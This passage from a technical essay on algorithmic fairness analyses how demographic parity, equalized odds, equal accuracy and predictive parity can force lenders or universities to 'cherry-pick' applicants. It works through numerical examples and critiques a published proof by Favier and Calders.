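The proof of Theorem 7 changes the rule in one group and leaves the other alone, so the lender has to know each applicant's group. The law may forbid the lender to act on that knowledge. US employment law, for instance, prohibits decisions based explicitly on protected characteristics such as race or sex, which lawyers call disparate treatment. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the US Supreme Court ruled against affirmative action in college admissions. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) concludes that an algorithm that openly favoured a disadvantaged group would probably be illegal in the United States, though European Union law might be more accommodating. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also acknowledge the moral objection that group cut-offs, unlike a single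 cut-off, don't hold everybody to the same standard.

One response is to look for the best rule that ignores group membership. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, worked out what that rule is. For demographic parity, a lender should accept someone with features x when

P(y = 1 | x) > c + λ(P(A | x) − c̄),

where P(A | x) is the probability that a person with these features belongs to group A, c and c̄ are constants that depend on the costs of errors, and λ sets the weight on fairness. If x includes group membership, P(A | x) is 0 or 1, and the formula gives one fixed cut-off per group. Otherwise the cut-off varies from person to person.

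With c = c̄ = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the group cut-offs are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Suppose the lender can't use group membership and two members of group B apply. The first scores 0.54 and has features that suggest a 75 per cent chance of belonging to A, so the cut-off is 0.55 and the lender rejects this person. The second scores 0.46 and has features that suggest a 25 per cent chance, so the cut-off is 0.45 and the lender accepts this person. The best group-blind rule therefore cherry-picks within group B, accepting the applicant with the lower score and rejecting the one with the higher score. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) also finds person-specific cut-offs when there are several sensitive features. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) describes a similar effect for numerical predictions, where the best fair predictor implicitly infers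 the hidden group.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, use this to answer the legal objection. They examine methods that use group membership during training but not when making decisions. If the other features fully reveal an applicant's group, a sufficiently powerful method of this kind can reproduce group cut-offs exactly, and they argue that it should be no less legally suspect than the cut-offs themselves. If the features only partly reveal the group, the method may favour people for irrelevant reasons. In their simulated hiring data, past employers had hired on work experience alone, and men had more of it. A group-blind model trained for near-parity used hair length as a substitute for sex. It rejected some short-haired women whom an unconstrained model would have hired and helped some long-haired men.

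Lipton and colleagues also prove that, for any given pair of acceptance rates, group cut-offs are at least as accurate as a group-blind rule. The best rule still has group cut-offs if a lender adds the condition that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a loan they would otherwise have received. These are good arguments against believing that blindness makes a rule fair, but they don't make group cut-offs lawful. Lipton and colleagues distinguish "treatment disparity", which means that a rule uses group membership, from the legal offence of disparate treatment, and they describe the legal status of treatment disparity as debated.

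Favier and Calders defend group cut-offs as transparent. They would estimate scores first and then apply any fairness policy as a separate step. This makes the policy easier for a court or the public to see, including when they want to prohibit it.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) offers a narrower reply, arguing that the Court's 2023 ruling objected to using racial classifications to favour one group in individual decisions. On this reading, a company may still compare models and choose one with less unequal results, and civil rights statutes already require it to avoid unnecessary disparities. This argument supports searching for such a model, but gives little support to a lender that applies a different cut-off to each race.

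Some universities group applicants by high school instead. Texas guarantees admission to its public university for students in the top 10 per cent of their high school class, and California introduced a similar programme after it banned the use of race in public university admissions in 1996. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) describes these plans as race-neutral ways to promote diversity. Mathematically, they set a separate cut-off for each school. If class rank follows the score, this rules out cherry-picking within a school but not within a racial group. A student at a competitive school may miss the top 10 per cent while a lower-scoring student of the same race gets in from another school.

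## Equalized odds as the overlap of two groups' achievable sets

Demographic parity fixes one quantity in each group. A lender below a group's frontier can hold that quantity constant and improve its decisions until it reaches the frontier. Equalized odds fixes two quantities, the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Together with the base rate, they determine the confusion matrix, so the lender has nothing left to vary within a group. It can only choose a single pair of rates that it can achieve in both groups.

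Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, used this fact to find the best rule that satisfies equalized odds. Their method starts with predictions from a trained model. The lender then adjusts the decisions using only the prediction, the applicant's group and random draws.

### The region each group can reach

Suppose the prediction is a yes or no, with false positive rate f and true positive rate t in some group. The achievable set is again a parallelogram. Its corners in ROC coordinates, with the false positive rate first, are (f, t) for following the prediction, (1 − f, 1 − t) for reversing it, (1, 1) for accepting everybody and (0, 0) for rejecting everybody.

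If "yes" means a high score, the upper corner is (0.125, 0.75) for group A and (0.3, 0.7) for group B. At a false positive rate of 0.3, group A can reach a true positive rate of 0.80, so B's corner lies strictly inside A's region. The rest of B's region also lies strictly inside A's, except for the shared corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the overlap is B's region.

When a score takes many values, the upper edge of each region is the group's ROC curve, with any dents filled by mixtures. The upper edge of the overlap is the lower of the two curves at each false positive rate. The lender looks for the best point on this edge.

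Hardt and colleagues proved two steps directly that also follow from results already described. The first is that the reachable points form a convex region. They showed this by writing out the acceptance probabilities, but the theorem of Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz gives convexity for every population. The second is that an optimal rule can be based on the true score and the group alone. Their proof replaces each applicant with a random member of the same group who has the same score, which is the averaging argument that moves each group to its own copy of the simplex. As with equal opportunity, a best rule exists because the two regions are closed and always share the diagonal.

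Hardt and colleagues' result about estimated scores doesn't come from cake-cutting theory. Let d be the largest error, over all groups, labels and cut-offs, in the share of people above a cut-off. They prove that if losses lie between 0 and 1, adjusting the estimated scores gives an expected loss at most 2√2·d higher than adjusting the true scores. An error of 0.01 therefore adds at most about 0.028 to the expected loss.

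### The best rule for groups A and B

Let a and b be the shares of A's high and low scorers whom the lender accepts, and let c and d now be the same shares in group B. If the groups are equally large and the lender wants accuracy, it has to

maximize 0.45 + 0.2a − 0.1b + 0.1c − 0.1d

subject to

0.75a + 0.25b = 0.7c + 0.3d (equal true positive rates),

0.125a + 0.875b = 0.3c + 0.7d (equal false positive rates),

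with all four shares between 0 and 1. This is a linear program, and its solution is c = 1, d = 0, a = 0.86 and b = 0.22. Group B keeps its best rule, "accept only the high scorers". To match B's rates, the lender accepts 86 per cent of the people in group A with a score of 0.9 and 22 per cent of those with a score of 0.3. Accuracy in group A falls from 0.80 to 0.70.

| Per 1,000 applicants in group A | Only high scorers | Equalized odds |
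|---|---|---|
| Would repay, accepted | 450 | 420 |
| Would repay, rejected | 150 | 180 |
| Would default, accepted | 50 | 120 |
| Would default, rejected | 350 | 280 |

The lender now cherry-picks, turning away 70 people with a score of 0.9 while accepting 110 with a score of 0.3.

Hardt and colleagues implement such a rule by drawing a cut-off at random, and they say that two cut-offs per group are enough, which is true when the ROC curve is continuous. Group A's cut-offs produce only three points, and (0.3, 0.7) lies inside the triangle they form, so the lender needs all three. It rejects everybody with probability 0.14, accepts only the high scorers with probability 0.64 and accepts everybody with probability 0.22.

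### When a group has to leave its frontier

The same thing happens whenever the two ROC curves meet only at the corners and nobody's label is certain. Equalized odds requires both groups to share one point (f, t). If the rule is on the frontier in both groups, this point lies on both curves, so it must be (0, 0) or (1, 1), and the lender either rejects or accepts everybody. Any other rule that satisfies equalized odds lies below at least one group's curve. In that group, some other rule has both a higher η and a higher ρ, so by the geometric test the lender is cherry-picking. Favier and Calders credit Hardt and colleagues with the first proof that a group-fairness requirement can make cherry-picking unavoidable.

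Different base rates alone do not make two groups' ROC curves differ. In an example from Hardt and colleagues, 88 per cent of one group and 12 per cent of the other have the positive label. In both groups, test results are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 1 for people with the positive label and mean −1 for the rest. The test is therefore equally informative in both groups, and the ROC curves coincide. A lender that accepts everyone with a result above 0 has a true positive rate of 0.84 and a false positive rate of 0.16 in each group.

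A result of 0 corresponds to a score of 0.88 in the first group and 0.12 in the second, so this rule uses two very different cut-offs, but it never picks someone over a higher-scoring member of the same group. It is right 84 per cent of the time, while a cut-off of 0.5 in both groups would be right 92 per cent of the time. Group A is forced off its frontier because the lender can predict repayment better in group A than in group B.

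### Levelling down

Group A loses from equalized odds and group B gains nothing, which philosophers call levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that fairness methods routinely level down. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can flag more Black patients, but this causes more false alarms. Once the developers will accept no more false alarms, they can close the remaining gap only by missing more cancers in white patients, which helps no Black patient.

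According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, the cause is the usual aim of maximizing accuracy at a given level of equality. Changing borderline decisions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have borderline cases, so the most accurate solution at that level raises one group's rate and lowers the other's. They saw both changes when they ran introductory examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They concede that they can't tell from these runs whether the decline was necessary.

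*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found a similar problem in a deployed system, which Meta built to comply with a legal settlement. The system reduced the disparities that the settlement measures but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities.

Mittelstadt and colleagues would set a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. This works well for equal opportunity, because a lender can always raise a true positive rate by accepting more people. With equalized odds, the lender can't bring group B up to A's rates, because (0.125, 0.75) is outside B's region. It could instead require a true positive rate of at least 0.7 and a false positive rate of at most 0.3 in both groups. Accepting only the high scorers meets both limits and keeps overall accuracy at 0.75.

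But the original complaint would remain. If a positive decision meant detention before trial, people who would not reoffend would be detained 2.4 times as often in group B as in group A. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) adds that "levelling up" could mean several different requirements, because someone still has to choose which rate gets a minimum. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) still aims for equality but gives each group a baseline it may not fall below. If A's baseline were its present pair of rates, no rule here could both respect that baseline and satisfy equalized odds.

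### The case for better data

Hardt and colleagues see the loss as an incentive for the lender to learn more about the worse-predicted group, because under equalized odds that group limits the lender's accuracy in both groups. Suppose better records changed group B's scores from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.75 and 0.25. Without a fairness requirement, overall accuracy would rise from 0.75 to 0.775. With equalized odds, it would rise twice as much, from 0.70 to 0.75, because the lender could improve its decisions in both groups.

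The difference is greater when group B is small. If B made up only 5 per cent of applicants, the same records would add a quarter of a percentage point without the equalized odds requirement and still 5 points with it. The requirement would therefore give a lender a reason to study a small minority it would otherwise ignore. However, better data on group A would add nothing until the data on B were as good.

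Fairness requirements can reduce a lender's profit. Hardt and colleagues applied several such requirements to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. They assumed a loan was profitable if the borrower had a more than 82 per cent chance of avoiding default.

| Requirement | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for all races | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
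| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The scores predicted default best for white borrowers. Equal opportunity let the lender use that greater accuracy, but equalized odds did not. Equalized odds also made loans slightly harder to get for people in every group who would have repaid. It therefore harms applicants as well as the lender, just as in group A, where 30 more applicants per 1,000 would be denied loans they would have repaid.

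Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can sometimes be justified as pressure for change. When opponents sued to stop same-sex marriages in Benton County, Oregon, the county suspended all marriage licences until the courts settled the question. Equalized odds can be defended in the same way, and the defence is strongest when whoever bears the loss can also remove its cause. For example, a lender that has never collected good records on group B can start collecting them. If B's repayments depend on events that nobody can foresee, the loss to group A is permanent and achieves nothing. Hardt and colleagues recommend their adjustment only when better features and more data are no longer an option, but by then an incentive to improve predictions can have little effect.

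### Which definitions can hold together

If two groups have the same false positive rate f and the same true positive rate t, their acceptance rates differ by

(π_A − π_B)(t − f).

For groups A and B, the difference in acceptance rates is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, and the lender accepts 54 per cent of A and 50 per cent of B. Demographic parity would require this difference to be zero, which happens only if the base rates are equal or t = f. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) reach the same conclusion from the geometry of the ROC plane in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*. In their mortgage example, a third of experienced workers and a tenth of young workers repay on time, and the bank satisfies both equalized odds and demographic parity with an exact division like the 30 per cent rule described earlier.

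Defrance and De Bie still count this combination as possible. They call a combination possible if every entry in both confusion matrices can still vary over some range, for a range of base rates, regardless of whether the decisions are any good. Of their twelve maximal combinations, seven contain two definitions and five contain three.

Equalized odds is also compatible with equal accuracy in this sense, and a rule that satisfies both can be useful. Accuracy is πt + (1 − π)(1 − f), which equals t for every base rate π if t = 1 − f. The best rule for groups A and B meets this condition, and its accuracy is 0.70 in both groups.

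Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove a more general limit in *The Pokémon Theorem*. If the features are distributed differently in the two groups, then for any finite list of criteria of a broad linear type that the groups satisfy, there is another criterion of that type that they violate. This holds even when base rates are equal. A lender therefore can't establish fairness by adding criteria to a checklist.

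### Relaxing equalized odds

A lender can instead allow a small gap between groups A and B in each of the two rates. The best option is then to keep B's rule unchanged and improve A's rates as far as the tolerance permits.

| Largest gap allowed | High scorers accepted in A | Low scorers accepted in A | Accuracy in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 22% | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 15% | 0.75 |
| 0.078 | 100% | 11% | 0.778 |
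| 0.175 | 100% | 0% | 0.80 |

At a tolerance of about 0.078, group A reaches its frontier and the lender no longer has to cherry-pick. The computation remains a linear program. Jiang and Dobriban handle any number of groups by adding a central value for each rate and requiring every group's rate to stay within half the tolerance of that value.

Matsui Smola and Smola bound what such compromises can achieve. Let g be the gap in acceptance rates and h the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. They measure how informative a rule is in a group by the difference between its true and false positive rates, and prove that

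|t − f| ≤ (g + h) / |π_A − π_B|

in each group. Exact equalized odds makes h zero and turns the bound into an equality, as in the example, where 0.04/0.1 = 0.4.

They also computed the best compromises on US census income data, Californian income data and COMPAS records, using ten random splits of each dataset. In all 30 cases, exact equalized odds gave the harder-to-predict group a rule as informative as the most informative cut-off on the model's score. When they relaxed the requirement, only the easier-to-predict group's decisions became more informative.

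## Fairness measures that can force cherry-picking

Equalized odds can force a lender to cherry-pick because it fixes two quantities in each group. A requirement that fixes only one quantity can have the same effect if that quantity measures how good the decisions are. For example, a lender that holds a group's accuracy constant can't improve its decisions for that group, because raising both η and ρ would raise accuracy. If its rule is more accurate in one group than in the other, the lender may have to make worse decisions in the first group to equalize accuracy.

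### The theorem

Favier and Calders turn this observation into a general result, their Theorem 9. Suppose that the fairness quantity F is a strict evaluation metric, the population has no atoms, and F is not constant along the population's frontier. Then there are two groups and an evaluation metric E such that every rule that maximizes

E − |F(A) − F(B)|

cherry-picks.

The theorem takes F and the population as given, and an adversary then chooses the groups and E. The result therefore doesn't establish whether a lender whose groups and metric are already settled will cherry-pick. Favier and Calders state that they don't claim every optimal rule cherry-picks, or that the problem arises for every way of dividing a population. If E is constant, for example, the lender has no incentive to cherry-pick.

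Accuracy and precision are both strict, so the theorem covers equal accuracy and predictive parity. It does not cover equal opportunity, equal false positive rates or demographic parity, because none of them compares a quantity that rises with both η and ρ.

The condition about the frontier excludes quantities that measure only how far a rule falls short of the best. Such a quantity has the same value for every threshold rule and a lower value for rules that cherry-pick. Favier and Calders write that, if nobody's label is certain, a fairness measure built from such a quantity is zero exactly when the rule doesn't cherry-pick. This claim is too strong, because the measure is also zero when the rule falls short by the same amount in both groups. This happens, for example, when two groups have identical scores and a lender decides every application by tossing a coin.

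### The proof

The proof has three parts: a point inside the achievable set, a pair of groups and a metric made to measure.

F takes a range of values along the frontier, and by continuity its values on some open region inside the achievable set also lie in that range. F is strict, so it rises along every horizontal and every vertical line. Points where ∂F/∂η is positive therefore lie arbitrarily close to every point of the region, and so do points where ∂F/∂ρ is positive. Both sets of points are open, so they overlap in the region. For any point q in the overlap, the contour line of F through q slopes downwards, and some threshold rule p on the frontier has the same value of F as q.

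The minority has to be slightly harder to predict than the majority, with the same base rate, so that its achievable set fits inside the majority's. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1, one way to split people is to put those with scores from 0.25 to 0.75 in one group and everyone else in the other. Both groups then have a base rate of 0.5, but the best accuracy is 0.625 in the middle group and 0.875 in the outer one. This difference is too large for the proof, so Favier and Calders cut the range of scores into thin slices and separate the middle from the outside within each slice.

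The two frontiers in this construction are supposed to meet only at the corners, but they also meet wherever a cut-off coincides with the edge of a slice. For example, with two slices and a cut-off of 0.5, both groups are at (0.375, 0.375). We can easily fix this by assigning 90 per cent of people to the groups at random and applying the original middle-and-outside split to the rest. The best accuracies are then 0.7375 and 0.7625, and the frontiers no longer touch between the corners.

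The evaluation metric E must be highest at p within the majority's achievable set, and highest at q among the minority's points with the same value of F as p. E can do both because no point on a downward-sloping line is better than another on both rates, so E can rank any of them highest. Favier and Calders then give E very little weight relative to the fairness gap, which forces the gap to zero, and make the minority very small, which lets the majority have p. They conclude that the minority gets q, which is inside its achievable set, so the rule cherry-picks.

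### A gap in the last step

This conclusion would follow if the lender applied E to each group separately and added the results. But Favier and Calders define an evaluation metric on the rates of the whole population. If the minority's share is w, those rates are

(1 − w) × (majority's rates) + w × (minority's rates).

Suppose w is 1 per cent. Moving the minority from (0.35, 0.35) to (0.20, 0.50) changes the population's rates by only 0.0015 each. The lender therefore evaluates E only very close to p, and the proof's peak at q does not affect the decision. The decision depends on the slope of E near p, so to a close approximation the lender chooses the minority's rates to maximize a weighted sum of η and ρ among the points with the required value of F.

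If F is accuracy, those points form a straight segment. A weighted sum is highest at one end of the segment unless the two weights are equal, and both ends are on the boundary of the achievable set. So shrinking the minority tends to push it away from q.

The theorem may still be true, and it is true for accuracy. If two groups have different best accuracies, and nobody in the harder group has a score of exactly 0.5, then equal accuracy limits both groups to the harder group's best, which that group can reach with only one pair of rates. The easier group must lower its accuracy to match, which it can do at many points inside its achievable set. If E is a product of the form η^x ρ^(1−x), the exponent x decides which of these points is best, and we can choose x so that the best point is inside the set. This argument doesn't need a tiny minority, and the group that suffers is the one that is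 easier to predict, which is the reverse of the published proof.

### Equal accuracy in groups A and B

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and the lender wants to maximize the product ηρ over the whole population but must be equally accurate in both groups. Maximizing ηρ is equivalent to maximizing the geometric mean of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, a common measure when one label is much rarer than the other.

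Accuracy in group B can't exceed 0.70, so the requirement limits η + ρ to at most 0.70 in each group and in the population. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. The product is therefore at most 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.1225, and only population rates of (0.35, 0.35) reach it. The only way to reach an accuracy of 0.70 in group B is to accept only the high scorers, which gives the group rates of (0.35, 0.35), so group A must have the same rates for the population to reach the maximum.

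If the lender accepts a share a of A's high scorers and a share b of its low scorers, this means

0.4 − 0.05a − 0.35b = 0.35 and 0.45a + 0.15b = 0.35.

The only solution is a = 23/30 and b = 1/30, so the lender rejects 23.3 per cent of the people in group A who score 0.9 and accepts 3.3 per cent of those who score 0.3. Every optimal rule does this, and nobody in group B gains from it.

The same rule is still optimal if the lender subtracts a penalty for the gap in accuracy instead of requiring equal accuracy, as long as the penalty is at least 0.2 units of ηρ per unit of gap.

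However, the lender gains little from cherry-picking. If it accepts three quarters of A's high scorers and none of the low scorers, accuracy in A is again 0.70 and nobody loses a place to a lower-scoring member of the same group. The product is then 0.12246, only 0.03 per cent below the maximum. Other exponents produce more cherry-picking, but the gain from it remains small. With exponents of about 0.44 on η and 0.56 on ρ, the best rule accepts 87.5 per cent of A's high scorers and 25 per cent of its low scorers, but the best rule without cherry-picking achieves a product within 1 per cent of the maximum. In these cases an optimizer would cherry-pick even though the gain is too small to detect in real data.

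### Predictive parity with a fixed target

Requiring equal precision can create a stronger incentive to cherry-pick. In the university example, the staff refuse to admit fewer men, so the men's precision is fixed and the women's has to match it. Suppose men and women apply in equal numbers and both have group A's scores. The university admits all the high-scoring men and 63.6 per cent of the low-scoring ones, so the men's precision is 2/3.

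If it admits a share p of the high-scoring women and a share r of the low-scoring ones, their precision is

(0.9p + 0.3r) / (p + r).

Setting this equal to 2/3 gives r = 7p/11, or about 0.636p. Every p above zero meets the requirement. The university treats women exactly as it treats men if p = 1, and it cherry-picks if p is any smaller.

Favier and Calders first suppose that the university maximizes the linear "immediate utility" of Corbett-Davies and colleagues, with a cost t for each person it admits. Among women this utility equals

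(3p/11)(2 − 3t).

If t is below 2/3, p = 1 is best and there is no cherry-picking. If t is above 2/3, every admission at this precision is a loss, so the university does best with p = 0. The bad outcome under linear utility is therefore exclusion: the university admits no women at all. (Precision is undefined when nobody gets in, so a strict regulator might demand at least one admission.)

Favier and Calders note that a cherry-picking rule might do better than both extremes on other metrics. One such metric is the product ηρ, again computed over all applicants.

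| Women admitted | (η, ρ) for women | ηρ for all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| All high scorers, 63.6% of low scorers | (0.127, 0.545) | 0.069 |
| 46.7% of high scorers, 29.7% of low scorers | (0.273, 0.255) | 0.080 |
| Nobody | (0.400, 0) | 0.072 |

The cherry-picking rule in the middle row is the best rule that meets the requirement. It beats equal treatment by 15 per cent, so this time the incentive to cherry-pick is large, in large part because the university refuses to reconsider its decisions about men. If it admitted only high scorers of both sexes, precision would be 0.9 for each sex and the product would be 0.158.

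### When the best applicants lose

In *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) found that predictive parity can force cherry-picking even when the decision-maker has a linear utility and can choose the common level of precision. Favier and Calders present their theorem as an extension of this work.

Once the precision is fixed, each accepted applicant brings the same average profit. If that profit is positive, the lender wants to accept as many people as it can at that precision. Baumann and colleagues prove that the way to do so depends on the group's base rate:

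- If the required precision is above the base rate, the lender accepts everyone above a cut-off.
- If it is below the base rate, the lender accepts everyone below a cut-off and rejects the people with the highest scores.

In the second case, cherry-picking is unavoidable. A lender that accepts people in order of score has a precision at least as high as the base rate, and the two are equal when it accepts everybody. To get a lower precision, it has to turn away some of its best applicants. In group A, where the base rate is 0.6, a lender that needs a precision of 0.56 can accept every low scorer but only 76 per cent of the high scorers.

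Baumann and colleagues illustrate this with three artificial populations. A lender earns 7 on a good loan and loses 3 on a bad one, so without a fairness requirement it would accept everyone with a score above 0.3.

| Population | Base rates (groups 0 and 1) | Accepted in group 0 | Accepted in group 1 | Common precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, equal sizes | 0.58 and 0.60 | above 0.27 | above 0.33 | 0.64 |
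| 2, equal sizes | 0.39 and 0.60 | above 0.44 | above 0.08 | 0.60 |
| 3, group 1 a tenth the size of group 0 | 0.39 and 0.60 | above 0.37 | below 0.84 | 0.56 |

The third population differs from the second only in the size of group 1, which is the smaller group. Changing the cut-off in the large group would now reduce the lender's profit a lot, so the lender adapts its decisions in group 1 to that cut-off. It rejects the top 12 per cent of group 1, whose average chance of repaying is about 0.90, and lends to people in the same group who are almost certain to default. With these score distributions, the lender earns about 3 per cent more than with the best pair of ordinary cut-offs.

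In the second population, the requirement doesn't cause cherry-picking, but it has a different unwelcome effect. It raises the cut-off for group 0, the disadvantaged group, and greatly lowers it for group 1, which few people would expect of a fairness measure.

Baumann and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS records, with 0.69 accuracy, and computed the best detention rules for white and non-white defendants under three weightings of the two kinds of error. None of the rules for predictive parity released the defendants with the highest risk. When failing to detain a reoffender was ten times as bad as detaining someone who would not reoffend, the cut-off without a fairness requirement was 0.15 for both groups. Predictive parity raised it to 0.27 for white defendants and lowered it to 0.05 for non-white defendants. Precision was then 0.49 in both groups, equal to the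 base rate of non-white defendants, which put the example on the boundary of the case where the best rule reverses. Baumann and colleagues note that the rule would have reversed if the non-white group had been much smaller.

They also study sufficiency, which requires equal precision and equal false omission rates, meaning that rejected people are equally likely to have the positive label in every group. They prove that the best rule under sufficiency treats people unfairly within all groups but one, except when the groups' best options happen to coincide, as they do for groups A and B. If the lender accepts all the high scorers and half the low scorers in A, but only the high scorers in B, both groups have a precision of 0.7 and a false omission rate of 0.3, without any cherry-picking.

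### Evidence from trained models

These results concern ideal optimizers that know the true scores. It is hard to tell whether real training methods cherry-pick, because an auditor would need the true scores to know who deserved to come first. Researchers have therefore measured how much a fairness method changes the order of people within a group, which is easier.

Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking individuals*, trained a small neural network on each of five datasets, applied seven fairness methods with their default settings, and compared the rankings before and after. Their measure is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of people, 0 if they agree on half the pairs and −1 if they agree on none. They also report the area under the ROC curve (AUC) within each group. These are their results for the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict which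 Americans had a high income in 1994, for the four methods that change the scores:

| Method | Tau: women, men | AUC: women, men |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 1, 1 | 0.811, 0.826 |
| Learning Fair Representations | 0.002, 0.034 | 0.501, 0.508 |
| Disparate Impact Remover | 0.726, 0.761 | 0.824, 0.835 |
| Adversarial Debiasing | 0.780, 0.812 | 0.834, 0.843 |
| Meta Fair Classifier | 0.640, 0.663 | 0.789, 0.816 |

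A tau of 0.78 means that about 11 per cent of pairs switched order. Learning Fair Representations ranked people essentially at random. At the default cut-off, it gave only 0.5 per cent of them a positive prediction, although 24 per cent had high incomes. This nearly equalized the acceptance rates, but the predictions seem to have no practical use.

Reranking isn't the same as cherry-picking, as the AUC column shows. Adversarial Debiasing reordered many people, but it ranked both women and men better than the original network did. The original network was therefore not the best available model, and some of the changes corrected its mistakes. Goethals and colleagues acknowledge that reranking can be an improvement. They also point out that models of similar quality often rank individuals differently, so part of the change may have nothing to do with fairness.

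Their most extreme result, on a dataset of American law students, also calls for caution. The Meta Fair Classifier had a tau of −0.87 in one group and −0.74 in the other. Its AUCs were 0.146 and 0.142, so reversing its scores would have given 0.854 and 0.858, about as good as the original network. This looks more like a label coded the wrong way round than a model trained to pick bad candidates.

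The measure can also miss cherry-picking. The method of Hardt and colleagues changes some decisions at random but not the scores, so tau stays at 1 even though people with high scores lose out to people with lower ones. Of the three methods that adjust decisions after training, the one that sets a separate cut-off for each group avoids this by design.

More recent studies have come closer to the question without answering it. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) reports an index of how unequally a model treats the members of a group. Of the methods it tested that act during training, only CNACR reduced this inequality compared with a standard classifier, by roughly 3 to 11 per cent depending on the dataset and the groups. But unequal scores can justify unequal treatment within a group, so a high index does not prove cherry-picking.

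*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) gives an example of a good fairness figure that hides poor decisions. A model trained on Lending Club loans predicted default far more often for low-income borrowers, with a ratio of 2.8 between the groups, which a correction reduced to 0.97. The corrected model predicted default for about 40 per cent of borrowers in every income quartile. The ratio alone does not show whether those were the riskiest 40 per cent.

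There seems to be no direct estimate of how often trained models cherry-pick. Favier and Calders expect it to happen fairly often, because their proof requires a minority that is harder to predict than the majority, and data on marginalized groups are often poor. Unequal predictability is common, but cherry-picking also requires a fairness quantity and a metric of a kind that can lead to it. In the equal-accuracy example, moreover, the harm falls on the group with the better data.

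### Scores that already contain bias

All of this assumes that the true scores determine who deserves what. If the records are biased, a rule that looks like cherry-picking may be correcting for that bias.

Goethals and colleagues distinguish a person's fair score from the score recorded in the biased data. They prove that group cut-offs on the recorded scores can reproduce every efficient rule for the fair scores if and only if the bias preserves the order within each group. In their example, women's recorded scores are 10 per cent too low at every level of education. The order within each group is unchanged, and a cut-off of 0.5 on the fair scores corresponds to recorded cut-offs of 0.5 for men and 0.45 for women.

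Suppose instead that the records understate the prospects of mothers more than those of other women. Then the fair order among women differs from the recorded one, and a lender must rerank women to treat them fairly. An auditor who relied on the recorded scores would accuse the lender of cherry-picking. In *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?* (2024), Favier and Calders argue that a method which reranks people within a group implicitly gives up the assumption that the group is free of internal bias. They find this worrying because the developers of many such methods never acknowledge it.

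Better modelling cannot always recover the fair order. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2023) report experiments in *Machine Learning Through Post-processing* in which adjusting decisions after training handled historical bias and errors in the recorded features. Errors in the labels were much harder to correct, because the adjustment relies on those labels. The arrest records in the COMPAS data are an example of labels with such errors.

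### Is fairness an optimization problem?

The full title of Favier and Calders's paper says that fairness is not an optimization problem. In a short summary, *When Fairness Optimization Goes Wrong*, they connect this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target. They would use fairness metrics to describe models but not to train them, and they stress that their work is "not a critique of fairness metrics".

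The paper opens with the example of an employer that hires the five best men and five randomly chosen women. The numbers are equal, but the best women lose out, and colleagues may conclude from the results that women are worse at the job. This is a good reason not to judge an employer by its hiring numbers alone, but a poor example of optimization gone wrong, because an employer maximizing staff quality subject to equal numbers would hire the five best women.

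The theorem is a better argument, but it supports a narrower claim than the title. It applies to objectives that reward overall performance, penalize differences in a strict quality metric and ignore the order of people within a group. An optimizer will violate any condition its objective omits if that improves the result even slightly, as the equal-accuracy example shows. The obvious remedy is to add the missing condition and optimize only over group cut-offs. This is still an optimization problem, and in the example it costs the lender 0.03 per cent.

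The authors' own advice, to estimate calibrated scores first and set group cut-offs afterwards, amounts to this remedy. Choosing those cut-offs well requires constrained optimization. The restriction to rules that accept everyone above a cut-off protects applicants from cherry-picking, and a developer has to impose it deliberately. Calibration does not provide this protection, since both the equal-accuracy rule and the reversed cut-offs of Baumann and colleagues come from optimizers with correct scores. A milder safeguard is to limit how many decisions a fairness adjustment changes. Among the mixtures of cut-offs that meet their targets, Jiang and Dobriban choose one that changes as few of the original decisions as possible.

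Sometimes the restriction makes the fairness criterion impossible to meet. No ordinary cut-off gives a precision below a group's base rate, so a university that insists on such a precision must either cherry-pick or admit nobody from that group. It then has to decide whether equal precision is worth having, which optimization can't determine. This is the strongest argument for the title, because somebody has to judge which measures and conditions belong in the objective, and in that sense fairness is more than an optimization problem. That was already true before Theorem 9, which adds that leaving out a condition can be harmful even when nobody intends to exploit the omission.

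## Convexity in training models under fairness constraints

In most of the examples so far, the lender knows everyone's true score and can choose any rule. Developers usually have only records of past cases, which they use to train a model by adjusting its parameters to minimize a measure of error, called the loss. If they also want the model to be fair, they can minimize the loss subject to a fairness constraint. A theory of this constrained training relies on Lyapunov's theorem, though without reference to cake-cutting.

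### Putting a price on a constraint

Take two equally large groups from an earlier example, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the first group and from 0 to 0.8 in the second. The lender wants the lowest error rate that is compatible with demographic parity. Let g be the first group's acceptance rate minus the second's, so that the constraint is g = 0. The Lagrangian replaces this constraint with a charge:

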